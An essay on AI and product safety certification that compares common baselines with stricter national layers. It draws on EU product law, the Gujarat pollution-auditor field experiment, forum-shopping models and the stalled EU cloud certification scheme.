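# Common baselines with stricter national layers in AI safety certification

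## How a common baseline with national supplements works

Some certification schemes divide safety requirements into two layers. The baseline is the set of requirements that every participating jurisdiction accepts, and a certifier checks a product against it once for all of them. A national supplement is a requirement or check that one jurisdiction adds for its own territory or its own purchases. Governments use versions of this arrangement for cloud services, medical devices and cars. The supplement is meant to catch problems that the baseline check missed, but it may only repeat that check, and applicants may take their products to the most lenient certifier.

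AI is a new and harder case for this arrangement. A developer typically releases a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available, in many countries at once, and each government would like its own assurance that the model is safe. Most governments have few means of getting that assurance. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), companies in the United States and China build most of the leading models, while the risks affect every country. The paper covers the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. Only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law, and outside the European Union none of these jurisdictions imposes a binding evaluation requirement on model developers.

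In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the president of the European Commission asked for something close to both layers in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the office of the President of Finland. They wanted mandatory testing before release, common standards, and access to trusted evaluation for countries in every region. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were absent. In December the British business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a national testing law because acting alone could restrict access to technology developed overseas, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). By that reasoning, a country that adds a strict national layer may have to go without the product.

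Events in June 2026 showed what can happen without an agreed procedure. The US government barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company shut both down for all customers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government and the UK AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced models, had both helped to test Fable's safeguards before launch. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern, which Anthropic understood to be a way around those safeguards. Anthropic has an interest in how the episode is seen, but Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), which does not presume the company is right on the technical question, also blames the lack of a trusted, standardised process for evaluating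 such a claim. It calls for a new US review agency with a path towards mutual recognition among allies. The government later lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, 2026).

### From requirement to certificate

A certificate results from a series of decisions by different people, and these decisions are easy to examine one at a time in EU product law. EU legislators draw on the European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008) as a template when they write safety law for a particular class of product.

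Under the template, a law should normally state only "essential requirements", expressed as results to achieve, and leave the technical detail to standards. Standards bodies then turn each result into something an engineer can measure. A manufacturer who follows a harmonised standard (one that a European standards body has adopted at the Commission's request) has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities treat the product as meeting the corresponding requirement. The manufacturer may instead prove some other way that the product meets the requirement.

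The next step is conformity assessment, the testing, auditing or document review that establishes whether a product or organisation meets the stated requirements. The certifier is the public or private body that does this work and issues the certificate or approval. Under the template, legislators may assign the assessment to public authorities, manufacturers or notified bodies. Notified bodies are certifiers, usually private, that a member state has designated to assess products under EU law. Cars instead go through type approval, in which a public authority decides from tests of a sample whether a manufacturer may sell a given model. Some certificates carry an assurance level, a grade for how demanding the requirements were and how thoroughly the certifier checked that they were met.

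A certificate is of little use abroad unless other jurisdictions recognise it. Under mutual recognition, jurisdictions agree to accept each other's certificates without repeating the assessment. Once products are on sale, authorities check them against the rules. This is called market surveillance, and *Good Practice for Market Surveillance* (2025) traces the task to an EU regulation of 2019. An authority that finds a danger can use the state's safeguard power, which is the legal right to restrict a product on its territory even though another state has approved it. In the EU template, the Commission does not have to take any further part if it and the member states agree that the restriction is justified, unless the fault lies in the harmonised standard itself.

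Certifiers also need oversight. Each EU member state has a notifying authority that designates certifiers, known as notified bodies. The authority can judge a certifier's competence itself or rely on accreditation, a formal check of competence by a national accreditation body. It then informs the Commission and the other states through a shared electronic register, according to ERA's *Notification*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency. Other states may object before a new notified body starts work, because it may also offer its services in their territory. At the international level, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated took over coordinating accreditation from two earlier organisations on 1 January 2026, according to BIPM's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*. UKAS, the British accreditation body, describes the principle of international acceptance as "accredited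 once, accepted everywhere".

In 2008, the European Parliament and Council conceded that the existing criteria had not secured a uniformly high level of performance among notified bodies, and they tightened the rules. The structure of the system gives a reason to expect uneven performance. One national authority supervises each notified body, but the body's certificates are valid in every member state, so most of the harm from a lenient body may fall outside the country that could discipline it. Trager and colleagues proposed certifying whole jurisdictions in a 2023 paper, which *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites.

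For frontier models, much of this chain does not exist yet. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) recommends the familiar sequence of regulation as the legal floor, standards as its technical translation and certification as the independent check. Standards are the weakest part of that sequence. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute promised, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), work on best practice that might later inform formal standards, but said it did not want to mandate requirements. Evaluators also use different methods, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that this makes their results difficult for others to verify or reproduce.

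General accreditation does not fill the gap. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) counts a country's membership of the international accreditation arrangements as one indicator of its capacity for cross-border AI enforcement and cooperation. That seems generous, because a national body can earn membership by supervising laboratories that test concrete and blood samples, even if nobody in the country can examine a frontier model.

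### Four kinds of supplement

National supplements differ in what they do to the baseline, and this matters more than how strict they sound.

An extra requirement covers something the baseline does not. If the baseline requires tests of whether a model helps with weapons and cyberattacks, one country might add a test of the model's medical advice in that country's language. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) supports such additions with the general argument that auditing the model itself improves many downstream applications, but high-risk settings still need checks fitted to them.

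A deeper check keeps the requirement the same but tests more thoroughly whether the developer meets it. Where the baseline accepts a developer's own test report, a national institute might rerun the tests, or spend another month attacking the safeguards with more access to the system. The developer doesn't need to redesign anything unless the institute finds a problem.

A replacement rule substitutes a national requirement for one in the baseline. The common certificate then can't be used to meet that requirement, and the applicant has to start again on that point. The complaint about duplicated work is most convincing here. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that developers facing several national institutes will not want to tailor access for each one, supply the same information repeatedly or go through many rounds of evaluation that yield the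 same evidence. Fragmentation means differing national requirements or procedures that force repeated work without a matching gain in safety. Replacement can also save work when a broader standard takes the place of a local one. Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois let developers meet certain state requirements through substantially equivalent federal standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026).

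A contradictory rule forbids what another country requires. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks on the model's safeguards. If one country required this retention for every user worldwide and another ordered immediate deletion, no single service could obey both, and the developer would have to split the product or leave a market.

Schwab and colleagues set out two opposing positions from the literature on how easily a developer can split a product by market. The first is that a developer can keep the trained model identical everywhere and vary only the paperwork, giving European customers a full set of risk assessments and everyone else the minimum. A strict documentation rule is then cheap to follow and does little for people elsewhere. The second is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself,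 and customising a model for each market costs too much, so the code becomes the global baseline for the companies that sign it. Both positions can be right about different supplements. A developer can confine a risk report to one country, but retraining changes the model for everybody unless the developer maintains two versions. A filter on a hosted service falls somewhere in between.

Some strict supplements have little to do with safety and mainly serve industrial or sovereignty aims, such as orders for domestic suppliers, data centres on home soil, or freedom from a foreign government's commands. Schwab and colleagues observe that much AI policy in the places they studied is about getting a fair share of the benefits, and that many governments see this as the more pressing half of the problem. A reasonable test of a supplement is whether it changes the chance of preventing or finding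 a dangerous defect. A rule that the provider must have its headquarters in the country will usually fail that test.

It will not always fail, as the June order shows. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the order as an escalation in Washington's effort to treat leading AI systems as national security assets. A foreign hospital that depended on such a model could fairly call continuity of supply a safety matter. But a government concerned about supply should name that risk explicitly, because a developer's domestic headquarters is no evidence that its model behaves well.

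### Minimum and full harmonisation

Whether a state may legally add a supplement depends on the type of harmonisation. Under minimum harmonisation, common rules set a floor and states may add stricter ones. For example, Article 5 of the EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, reproduced in RGPD's *Minimum harmonisation*, lets states adopt or keep rules for a higher level of cybersecurity as long as those rules are consistent with the states' other obligations under EU law. Under full harmonisation, the common rules are also a ceiling. According to *Limits to European Harmonisation of Criminal Law*, states can neither introduce nor keep laws other than those in the EU act.

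A common baseline does not determine whether a country with stricter rules must admit products that another country has certified only to the baseline. Klamert (2015), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About Harmonisation*, calls the relationship between minimum harmonisation and mutual recognition close but often unclear. Suppose one country requires more than the baseline and its neighbour does not. If the stricter country must admit any product with the neighbour's certificate, its extra requirements bind only manufacturers that certify at home, which gives them a reason to certify in the neighbouring country instead. If it may apply its own rules to imports, those rules protect its residents, but a single certificate no longer gives access to every market.

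Full harmonisation removes this difficulty, but applicants can still choose among certifiers who apply the same rules with different degrees of care. Forum shopping means choosing a certifier or jurisdiction because you expect easier treatment there. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, hope that more consistent AI rules will help to prevent it, but consistent rules will not be enough. The EU's AI Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, national programmes in which companies try out AI systems under an authority's supervision. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) notes that the Commission can issue guidelines to give participation the same legal effect across the Union, but warns that national authorities may still run their sandboxes differently. Companies would then have a reason to choose the most lenient authority, since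 participation would have the same legal effect everywhere.

### A worked example with invented numbers

The figures in this example are invented. Three countries have one certifier each. If a product has a particular dangerous defect, certifier A detects it with probability 0.9, B with probability 0.8 and C with probability 0.5. Assume for now that their results are independent given the defect, so whether A detects it doesn't change the probability that B or C will.

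Without recognition, each country relies on its own certifier and gets that certifier's detection rate. If one certificate becomes valid everywhere, an applicant who wants to pass easily goes to C, and detection drops to 0.5 in all three countries. Detection falls most in A's home country, although A works as carefully as before.

The result is worse if a refused applicant may take the unchanged product to the next certifier and certifiers don't share their refusals. The product then fails only if all three detect the defect, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36, so it passes with probability 0.64. The three certifiers together are a weaker barrier than C alone, because the applicant needs only one of them to miss the defect.

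A national check raises detection in the country that runs it. Suppose the applicant obtains a certificate from C, and one country then runs its own check, which catches 40 percent of what C missed. C misses half of the cases, so the check recovers 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and detection in that country rises from 0.5 to 0.7. In the other two countries, detection stays at 0.5 unless they learn of the finding and act on it. If the country running the check is A's, it is still worse off than before recognition, when its detection rate was 0.9.

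This result depends heavily on the independence assumption. Real certifiers follow the same standards and often use the same equipment, and in AI they may run the same benchmarks. At the opposite extreme, their blind spots nest, so a stronger certifier finds everything a weaker one finds, and more. A national check that finds 40 percent of defects on its own would also find 40 percent of the defects C missed if its results were independent of C's, but none of them if its blind spots nested with C's.

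| Arrangement | Detection, independent results | Detection, nested blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant picks the weakest certifier | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Refused applicant tries all three, refusals secret | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Weakest certifier plus a national check | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| All three certifiers must approve | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Shared blind spots make shopping around less rewarding, since A and B can also detect any defect that C can. They also make extra layers less valuable. A supplement that repeats the baseline's test by the same method may add almost nothing, while a mediocre test that examines the product in a different way can add a good deal. The useful measure of a national check is therefore the share of defects it finds in products that are already certified, since its overall hit rate can mislead.

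These numbers leave out sound products that are wrongly refused. Suppose each certifier also refuses a sound product 10 percent of the time, again independently. About 27 percent of sound products fail if all three certifiers must approve, but only 0.1 percent fail if one approval is enough and the applicant can try all three. Applicants can therefore have a legitimate reason to seek a second opinion, and a ban on reapplying would be too blunt. A milder remedy is to share refusals, so that the next certifier knows where the last one found a problem.

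### Five questions for any scheme

Which row of the table a real scheme resembles depends on the answers to five questions.

1. Who chooses the certifier? EU product laws may leave the choice of notified body to the manufacturer. If an authority assigned certifiers instead, no applicant could pick the weakest.
2. Who pays? An applicant who pays the certifier can reward leniency with repeat business, a problem that researchers studied in a field experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.
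3. Does the national layer reuse the baseline's evidence? Reuse frees money and staff for whatever is new. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* suggests modular safety arguments, with components that a developer can switch on for a given jurisdiction and assurance level. Reused evidence brings its blind spots along, however.
4. Do certifiers share refusals? With independent results, secrecy lowered detection in the example from 0.5 to 0.36.
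5. Who can overrule a certificate, and where does the decision take effect? An EU state that uses its safeguard power restricts a product on its own territory. The American order of June 2026 led to a shutdown in every country where Anthropic had customers.

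## What the Gujarat experiment shows about auditors chosen by the firms they check

Some of the clearest evidence on what happens when applicants choose and pay their own certifier comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment run with the state's environmental regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The researchers changed how pollution audits worked for about half of 473 industrial plants and kept the existing system for the rest.

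### The ordinary audit and the experimental one

Gujarat's High Court introduced the audits in 1996 because government inspections had failed to enforce the pollution limits. Under the ordinary system, a plant hires a private audit firm, which visits three times a year, samples the plant's air and water emissions, and reports to both the plant and the board. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors needed specified degrees and a fresh certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off an auditor who filed inaccurate reports.

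Audit prices were low enough to suggest that many auditors were not doing the work. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit (roughly $480 at the time), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. An auditor who had agreed on the result beforehand didn't need to take samples, and so could charge less than one who did.

For the treated plants, the researchers changed four things during 2009 and 2010:

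1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that one.
2. They paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool, 45,000 rupees in the first year, whatever the report contained.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeats earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

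Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at some of the untreated plants. These readings did not affect anyone's pay, but they let the researchers compare auditors' accuracy under the two systems. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups.

### False reports and pollution both fell

At the untreated plants, auditors reported 93 percent of readings for suspended particulate matter (airborne dust and droplets) as within the limit, but 59 percent of the repeat measurements were above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the repeats. Across all pollutants, the auditors' readings averaged 0.3 standard deviations below the repeats, and 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

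Cleanups on audit day could explain part of this gap, though they don't fit the pattern very well. Plants knew the date of the audit but not of the repeat visit, so they may have cleaned up for the day, and a low reading could be honest. But a plant that runs its filters hard for a day should produce some very low readings, and the auditors reported fewer very low particulate readings than the colleges did. Treated plants also knew their audit dates, yet most of the gap disappeared among them.

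The treatment cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent, which left roughly 5 in every 100 readings. In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both groups at once, and the same firms reported higher pollution at plants that had not hired them. So the treatment did not simply attract more honest firms. (The within-firm estimate is less certain when the comparison is with repeat readings, where it narrowly misses statistical significance.)

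Average pollution at the treated plants fell by 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely in water. This estimate is sensitive to a few very dirty untreated plants, and capping the top 1 percent of readings reduces it to 0.11. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and were still over the limit afterwards. Honest reports changed behaviour mainly where a heavy penalty was likely to follow. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

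### Which change did the work

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. This gap matters to anyone designing a certification scheme, because adding spot checks is much easier than taking away an applicant's choice of certifier.

Some evidence comes from outside the randomisation. When accuracy pay began in the second year, the pollution reported in treated plants' audits jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend. This suggests that the pay had an effect, though something else could have changed at the same time. More tentatively, auditors at untreated plants reported more accurately after a recent repeat visit to one of their clients, so the prospect of a recheck may matter even when the plant picks the auditor. Extra income alone probably does not make auditors honest,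 since an audit firm's higher earnings from treated plants would have been available for its work at untreated plants too.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. If plants can still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency will keep attracting clients despite occasional rechecks. If nobody rechecks the audits, an auditor can pocket a higher fee or return some of it to the client. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of sampling. I find nothing wrong with this reasoning, but nobody tested the partial reforms.

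A country that randomly rechecked foreign certificates would adopt one part of the package tested in Gujarat, and the results don't show how much that part achieves alone.

The direction of the result is unsurprising, but its size was harder to guess, and Gujarat had kept the old arrangement for over a decade although regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that it produced unreliable information. The blogger gulzar05 (2015) calls the main finding obvious and the ordinary system a straw man, since some Indian states already assigned independent auditors at random to small engineering works. According to 3ie (2019), which supported the study, the board approved random assignment, a fixed fee and rechecks in 2012 and put them into force in January 2015. India's national audit rules of 2025 also assign auditors at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate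 Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025). Policy Circle argues in *Environment Audit Rules 2025* that Indian auditing still needs a pooled fee, so that firms do not pay their auditors directly.

### Why an applicant might want a demanding certifier

Gujarat's plants mostly wanted leniency, but applicants elsewhere sometimes seek out a strict certifier. Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, explain this choice as a trade-off in which a tougher certifier is less likely to approve a product, but its approval persuades more buyers.

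Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2006) restate the model in a simple form in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*. A buyer's benefit from a product is a + b + c, where a is the appeal that everyone can see, b is hidden quality, unknown to both buyers and the applicant, and c is any concession to buyers, such as a free patent licence. Buyers adopt the product if they expect the total to be at least zero. Events then run in three steps.

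1. The applicant chooses a certifier and a concession. Certifiers differ in the weight, α, that they give to the applicant's profit, π(c), so a higher α means a more lenient certifier.
2. The certifier learns b and endorses the product if a + b + c + απ(c) ≥ 0. A lenient certifier therefore approves some products that leave buyers worse off.
3. Buyers, who know how lenient the certifier is, work out the average hidden quality of the products it would approve, and decide whether to adopt.

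The applicant doesn't know b, so its choice of certifier reveals nothing about b directly. But the choice determines how much buyers can learn from an approval.

To illustrate the result with invented numbers, suppose b is equally likely to fall anywhere between −10 and 10, and ignore concessions. A lenient certifier approves anything with b of at least −8, while a demanding one requires at least 2. The strong product has a visible appeal of −1, and the weak one has −6.

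| | Lenient certifier | Demanding certifier |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of approval | 90% | 40% |
| Average hidden quality if approved | 1 | 6 |
| Buyer's expected benefit, strong product | 0 (adopts) | 5 (adopts) |
| Buyer's expected benefit, weak product | −5 (refuses) | 0 (adopts) |

A strong applicant can use a lenient certifier because buyers need only a little reassurance, but a weak applicant needs a demanding one because buyers would ignore an easier approval. In the full model, weaker applicants also make larger concessions.

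Chiao and colleagues checked the predictions against nearly 60 bodies that set technical standards, mostly in computing and telecommunications. As predicted, bodies friendlier to a technology's owners demanded fewer concessions from them, although the relationship was weaker in fields with few competing bodies. This support for the theory is modest, because the sample contains only organisations that had survived and the findings are correlations in their rules.

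### Bystanders and identical certificates

Lerner and Tirole conclude that regulation cannot improve on private choices for mildly attractive standards, and that partial regulation lowers welfare for attractive ones. A reform like Gujarat's would be a mistake if these conclusions held for safety certification, but they depend on two assumptions that often fail there.

The model counts only the applicant and the buyers. People who live downstream of a textile plant don't buy the audit, and most don't buy the cloth. If each product sold in the example caused bystanders a loss of 3, the strong applicant would still go to the lenient certifier and buyers would still break even. For buyers and bystanders together to break even, the certifier would have to require hidden quality of at least −2 and approve only 60 percent of applications. The applicant has no reason to choose such a certifier, and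 buyers have no reason to insist on one.

The other assumption is that buyers can tell certifiers apart. If both certifiers issue the same mark, the weak applicant also prefers the one that approves 90 percent. Buyers who trust the mark lose 5 on average, and buyers who distrust it refuse even the weak products whose hidden quality is high. In both cases, the demanding certifier loses its customers. EU product law comes close to creating this situation deliberately by giving certificates from different notified bodies the same legal effect. The patients in Europe's breast implant fraud could not choose which body the manufacturer used.

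Secrecy about refusals makes approvals even harder to judge. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013) argue in *Fear of Rejection?* that certifiers may keep the names of rejected applicants secret because applicants want to avoid the stigma and because secrecy can increase a certifier's market power. Certifiers competing for business may therefore share refusals only if a rule requires it.

### Does reputation keep certifiers honest?

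Defenders of private certification reply that a certifier depends on its reputation and will lose business if its approvals prove worthless. This works only if someone can observe how accurate the certifier is and is willing to reward accuracy.

Gujarat offers a test of reputation because the head of its pollution board said the board knew the good auditors from the bad. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured the accuracy of 17 audit firms hired by the plants they audited. Fifteen under-reported pollution on average, seven of them by a statistically significant margin, and the worst by 1.5 standard deviations. But a few accurate firms stayed in business even though most clients wanted inaccurate reports.

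An auditor at the 75th percentile of accuracy earned about 12 percent more per audit than one at the 25th, though with so few firms this could be chance. The more accurate auditor's clients also faced 22 percent fewer costly penalties, a result less likely to be chance. Duflo and colleagues think cleaner plants hired accurate auditors to signal to the board that they would comply, while dirtier plants stayed with lenient ones.

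This reverses the sorting in Lerner and Tirole's model, where the strong applicant picks the lenient certifier. The difference probably arises because a plant knows how much it pollutes, while the applicant in the model does not know its product's hidden quality. Reputation thus supported a small market for honest auditors, but they served the plants that least needed monitoring.

Credit ratings are a harder case for the view that reputation keeps certifiers honest, because the agencies are few and well known. In a 2011 study cited by Duflo and colleagues, Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Reputation probably restrains certifiers to some degree, but neither the Gujarat audit market nor the credit rating market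 gives much reason to rely on it alone.

### Carrying the result to other fields

Pollution is unusually easy to recheck. A second team can return within days, use the same instruments and compare the readings. Certifiers rely partly on judgement to decide whether a factory's quality controls are adequate or whether an AI model's safeguards would withstand a determined attacker, so two careful certifiers may disagree. Tying their pay to a recheck could then teach them to predict what the second team will conclude.

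Random assignment also costs more where a certifier needs months to understand a product. Duflo and colleagues therefore suggest assigning financial auditors for longer than a year. Gujarat started from a very low point, with audits selling for less than the measurements cost, so a scheme whose certifiers already do most of the required checks has less to gain. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the recheckers might eventually collude with the auditors.

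The board also had authority over every plant in the experiment, an advantage that international schemes usually lack. A plant in the treated group could not use an auditor in another state instead. Under mutual recognition, applicants could avoid random assignment in one country as easily as they could avoid its stricter rules.

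## The European cloud security scheme and the national schemes it would replace

Cloud services are computing power, storage and software that customers rent over the internet. A hospital that moves its records to a cloud provider can't inspect the provider's data centres, so it relies on a security certificate. Several EU countries wrote their own certification schemes, and a provider that sells in all of those countries has to repeat many of the same checks. In 2019 the EU created a way to replace the national schemes with a single one. By June 2026 it had not adopted that scheme, mainly because member states disagreed about whether the highest certification level should exclude providers that answer to a foreign government.

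### The Cybersecurity Act of 2019

The European Union's *Cybersecurity Act* (2019) set up a procedure for writing common certification schemes for digital products and services. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, drafts a scheme, usually at the European Commission's request, and the Commission adopts it. The Commission has already adopted one for IT products, based on the international Common Criteria standard.

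A scheme can have up to three assurance levels. At the basic level, the certifier reviews at least the technical documentation, and the scheme may let providers assess themselves. At the substantial level, the certifier also checks for publicly known vulnerabilities and tests whether the security functions work. At the high level, testers also attack the product or service as a skilled intruder would. Accredited certifiers normally issue certificates at the two lower levels, but a high-level certificate must come from a national authority or from a certifier with its approval. Every member state recognises these certificates. The legislators wanted a uniform framework partly to prevent "certification shopping" between stricter and more lenient states, according to a recital (an explanatory clause) reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *TITLE III*.

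Certification is voluntary unless EU or national law requires it, and that exception could become large. Eckhardt and Hoffmann (2025), in *EU Cloud Certification at an Impasse*, point out that the NIS2 directive lets member states require "essential" and "important" organisations to use only certified products and services. Those organisations include energy companies, banks, healthcare providers, public administrations and food companies. A German draft law of July 2024 would have let the interior ministry impose this requirement by order.

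Under the Act, once a European cybersecurity certification scheme covers the same services as a national one, the national scheme ceases to have effect on a date the Commission sets. Existing certificates remain valid until they expire, but states may not start new schemes for those services. This amounts to full harmonisation of certification, so a state can require its power companies to use services certified at the high level but can't create a stricter level of its own.

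The lapse rule applies to the services that the European scheme covers, without distinguishing between individual requirements. Suppose a national cloud scheme has ten requirements and the European one includes eight of them. On a literal reading, the whole national scheme lapses, including the two requirements with no European equivalent. The main exception is for national security. According to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Recital 94*, states should remain free to adopt or keep national schemes for that purpose.

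### What France, Germany and Spain require

Of the three schemes, France's SecNumCloud has the strictest rules on foreign control. ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, sets the requirements, and an approved evaluation firm audits the provider against them. ANSSI then decides whether to grant the qualification, which lasts up to three years, with follow-up audits. Most of the requirements cover ordinary security matters such as access rights, encryption and incident handling. The 2022 version added protection against foreign law. The provider must have its head office in the EU and keep customers' data there. A single non-EU shareholder may hold at most 24 percent of the company, and all non-EU shareholders together may hold at most 39 percent.

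Germany's C5 is a catalogue of security criteria from the federal cybersecurity agency, BSI. An independent auditor examines the provider's controls and writes a report for customers, and BSI doesn't issue certificates. A type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date, and a type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. C5 deals with foreign law mainly through disclosure. The provider must state where it processes data, which country's law applies and how it handles requests from government investigators, and the customer decides whether that is acceptable.

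Spain's National Security Scheme (ENS) is broader, covering the information systems of public bodies and their private suppliers, including cloud providers. Each system falls into a basic, medium or high category depending on how much harm an incident could do. Operators may assess basic systems themselves, while medium and high systems need an audit at least every two years. Private suppliers get their certificate from an accredited certifier. The ENS has no ownership cap.

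These three schemes overlap heavily on technical controls, so a provider selling in all three countries will show much of the same evidence to different assessors. They differ more in who makes the final judgement: a state agency in France, the customer in Germany, and, for most suppliers of sensitive systems in Spain, a certifier.

Sovereignty rules are less common than the European argument might suggest. Cullen International (2026), a regulatory research firm, surveyed 19 EU countries and found that five had sovereignty or data residency requirements in their cloud schemes as of April 2026: the Czech Republic, France, Italy, Poland and Slovakia. Some cap foreign shareholdings, while others require providers to have their seat in the EU or to be legally independent of foreign jurisdictions. National cloud schemes also differ in legal form. France and Germany build on security certification,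 but Czech and Slovak authorities must authorise a provider before it can serve public administrations. The lapse rule concerns certification schemes, so it is less clear that it would apply to an authorisation.

### The drafts of 2020, 2023 and 2024

ENISA released the first draft of the European cloud scheme, usually called EUCS, in December 2020. According to *Technical is political* (Bômont, 2025), the draft had three assurance levels and covered matters such as encryption, malware protection and infrastructure resilience. Like C5, it dealt with foreign law only by requiring providers to disclose where they kept data and which legal systems applied.

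After a public consultation, the Commission asked ENISA to add requirements at the highest level that would keep data out of reach of non-European jurisdictions. Providers would have to store and process the data only in the EU, have their headquarters in Europe and be majority European-owned. In July 2022, Denmark, Estonia, Greece, Ireland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden signed a joint paper against this "sovereignty requirement". France, Italy, Spain and Germany supported the requirement. ENISA's draft of May 2023 nevertheless included rules on data location and guarantees that European law would take precedence. Twelve states, led by the Netherlands, then opposed the draft.

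A third draft in March 2024 dropped the requirement and left the matter to national regulators. Member states put off the votes planned for that year. In September 2024 the Council, which represents national governments, urged the Commission to speed up, and in December it asked for a leaner, faster and more transparent way of developing schemes. The cloud scheme still had no final draft in February 2026, according to Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 Changes to the EU cybersecurity certification framework* (2026).

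Sovereignty was left to national regulators, but it was unclear what they could still do about it once the lapse rule applied. France could invoke national security, which is a convincing argument for a defence ministry but much less so for a school. It could instead buy only from providers that hold the European certificate and also meet an ownership condition, but this would bind only public buyers and would have to comply with procurement and trade law. It could also argue that an ownership test isn't cybersecurity certification, so the lapse rule doesn't apply to it. That argument would be hard to reconcile with the two years the French government had spent arguing that ownership belonged in a cybersecurity scheme.

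Large European companies condemned the third draft. Bômont reports that they feared it would fragment the market, and that many also feared providers would seek certification in the most lenient states. Both problems can occur together only on different requirements. If France may still apply its own ownership rule, an easy certificate from another state doesn't win a provider French public contracts. But France might keep that rule and still have to trust another country's certifier on encryption.

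### Why both sides had reason to block the scheme

The lapse rule meant that any state with a strict national scheme would lose it if the EU adopted a more modest common one.

| Outcome | State with a strict national scheme | State content with American providers |
|---|---|---|
| No European scheme | Keeps its rules | Keeps its choice of providers |
| Scheme with the sovereignty clause | Sees similar rules across the EU | May lose its main providers at the top level |
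| Scheme without the clause, national schemes lapse | Loses its rules | Gets a common certificate and keeps its providers |
| Scheme without the clause, national additions allowed | Keeps its rules | Gets a common certificate that doesn't open every market |

The strict state would rather have no scheme than the third outcome, and the other state would rather have no scheme than the second. Only the fourth outcome leaves both at least roughly as well off as before. States can therefore agree more easily on a baseline that lets them keep their supplements, although the common certificate is then less useful to applicants.

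The voting rules helped turn these preferences into a deadlock. Eckhardt and Hoffmann explain that the Commission can't adopt a scheme until a committee of member states has given its opinion. A favourable opinion takes at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. France, Germany, Italy and Spain together have more than half the population, so they could withhold it. The twelve states that opposed the 2023 draft were one short of blocking it by number alone, but they could also have blocked it if they represented more than 35 percent of the population. The Commission can take a blocked draft to an appeal committee and adopt it unless a qualified majority votes against it, but forcing a scheme on several large countries would be a poor way to introduce a certificate meant to create trust.

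This account fits France better than it fits some of its allies. Germany supported the sovereignty clause although C5 has no comparable rule to lose, and Spain supported it although the ENS has no ownership cap. Poland signed the paper against the clause, yet its cloud scheme is among the five in which Cullen International found sovereignty or residency rules. Bômont gives more weight to industrial ties and differing views of the threat. Many French companies had spent heavily to meet SecNumCloud's requirements, while the Netherlands and Poland already had agreements with large American providers. The lapse rule made the outcome matter more, but the governments would have disagreed about American providers without it.

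### The argument over American providers

Supporters of the clause first cite the market share of American companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about 65 percent of the European cloud infrastructure market in 2024, by Bômont's figures, and European providers held 15 percent. American laws such as the CLOUD Act allow US authorities to demand data from American companies even when the servers are abroad. In June 2025 the head of legal affairs at Microsoft France told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French consent, though he added this had not happened. Supporters also point out that the clause would protect European data from Chinese intelligence law.

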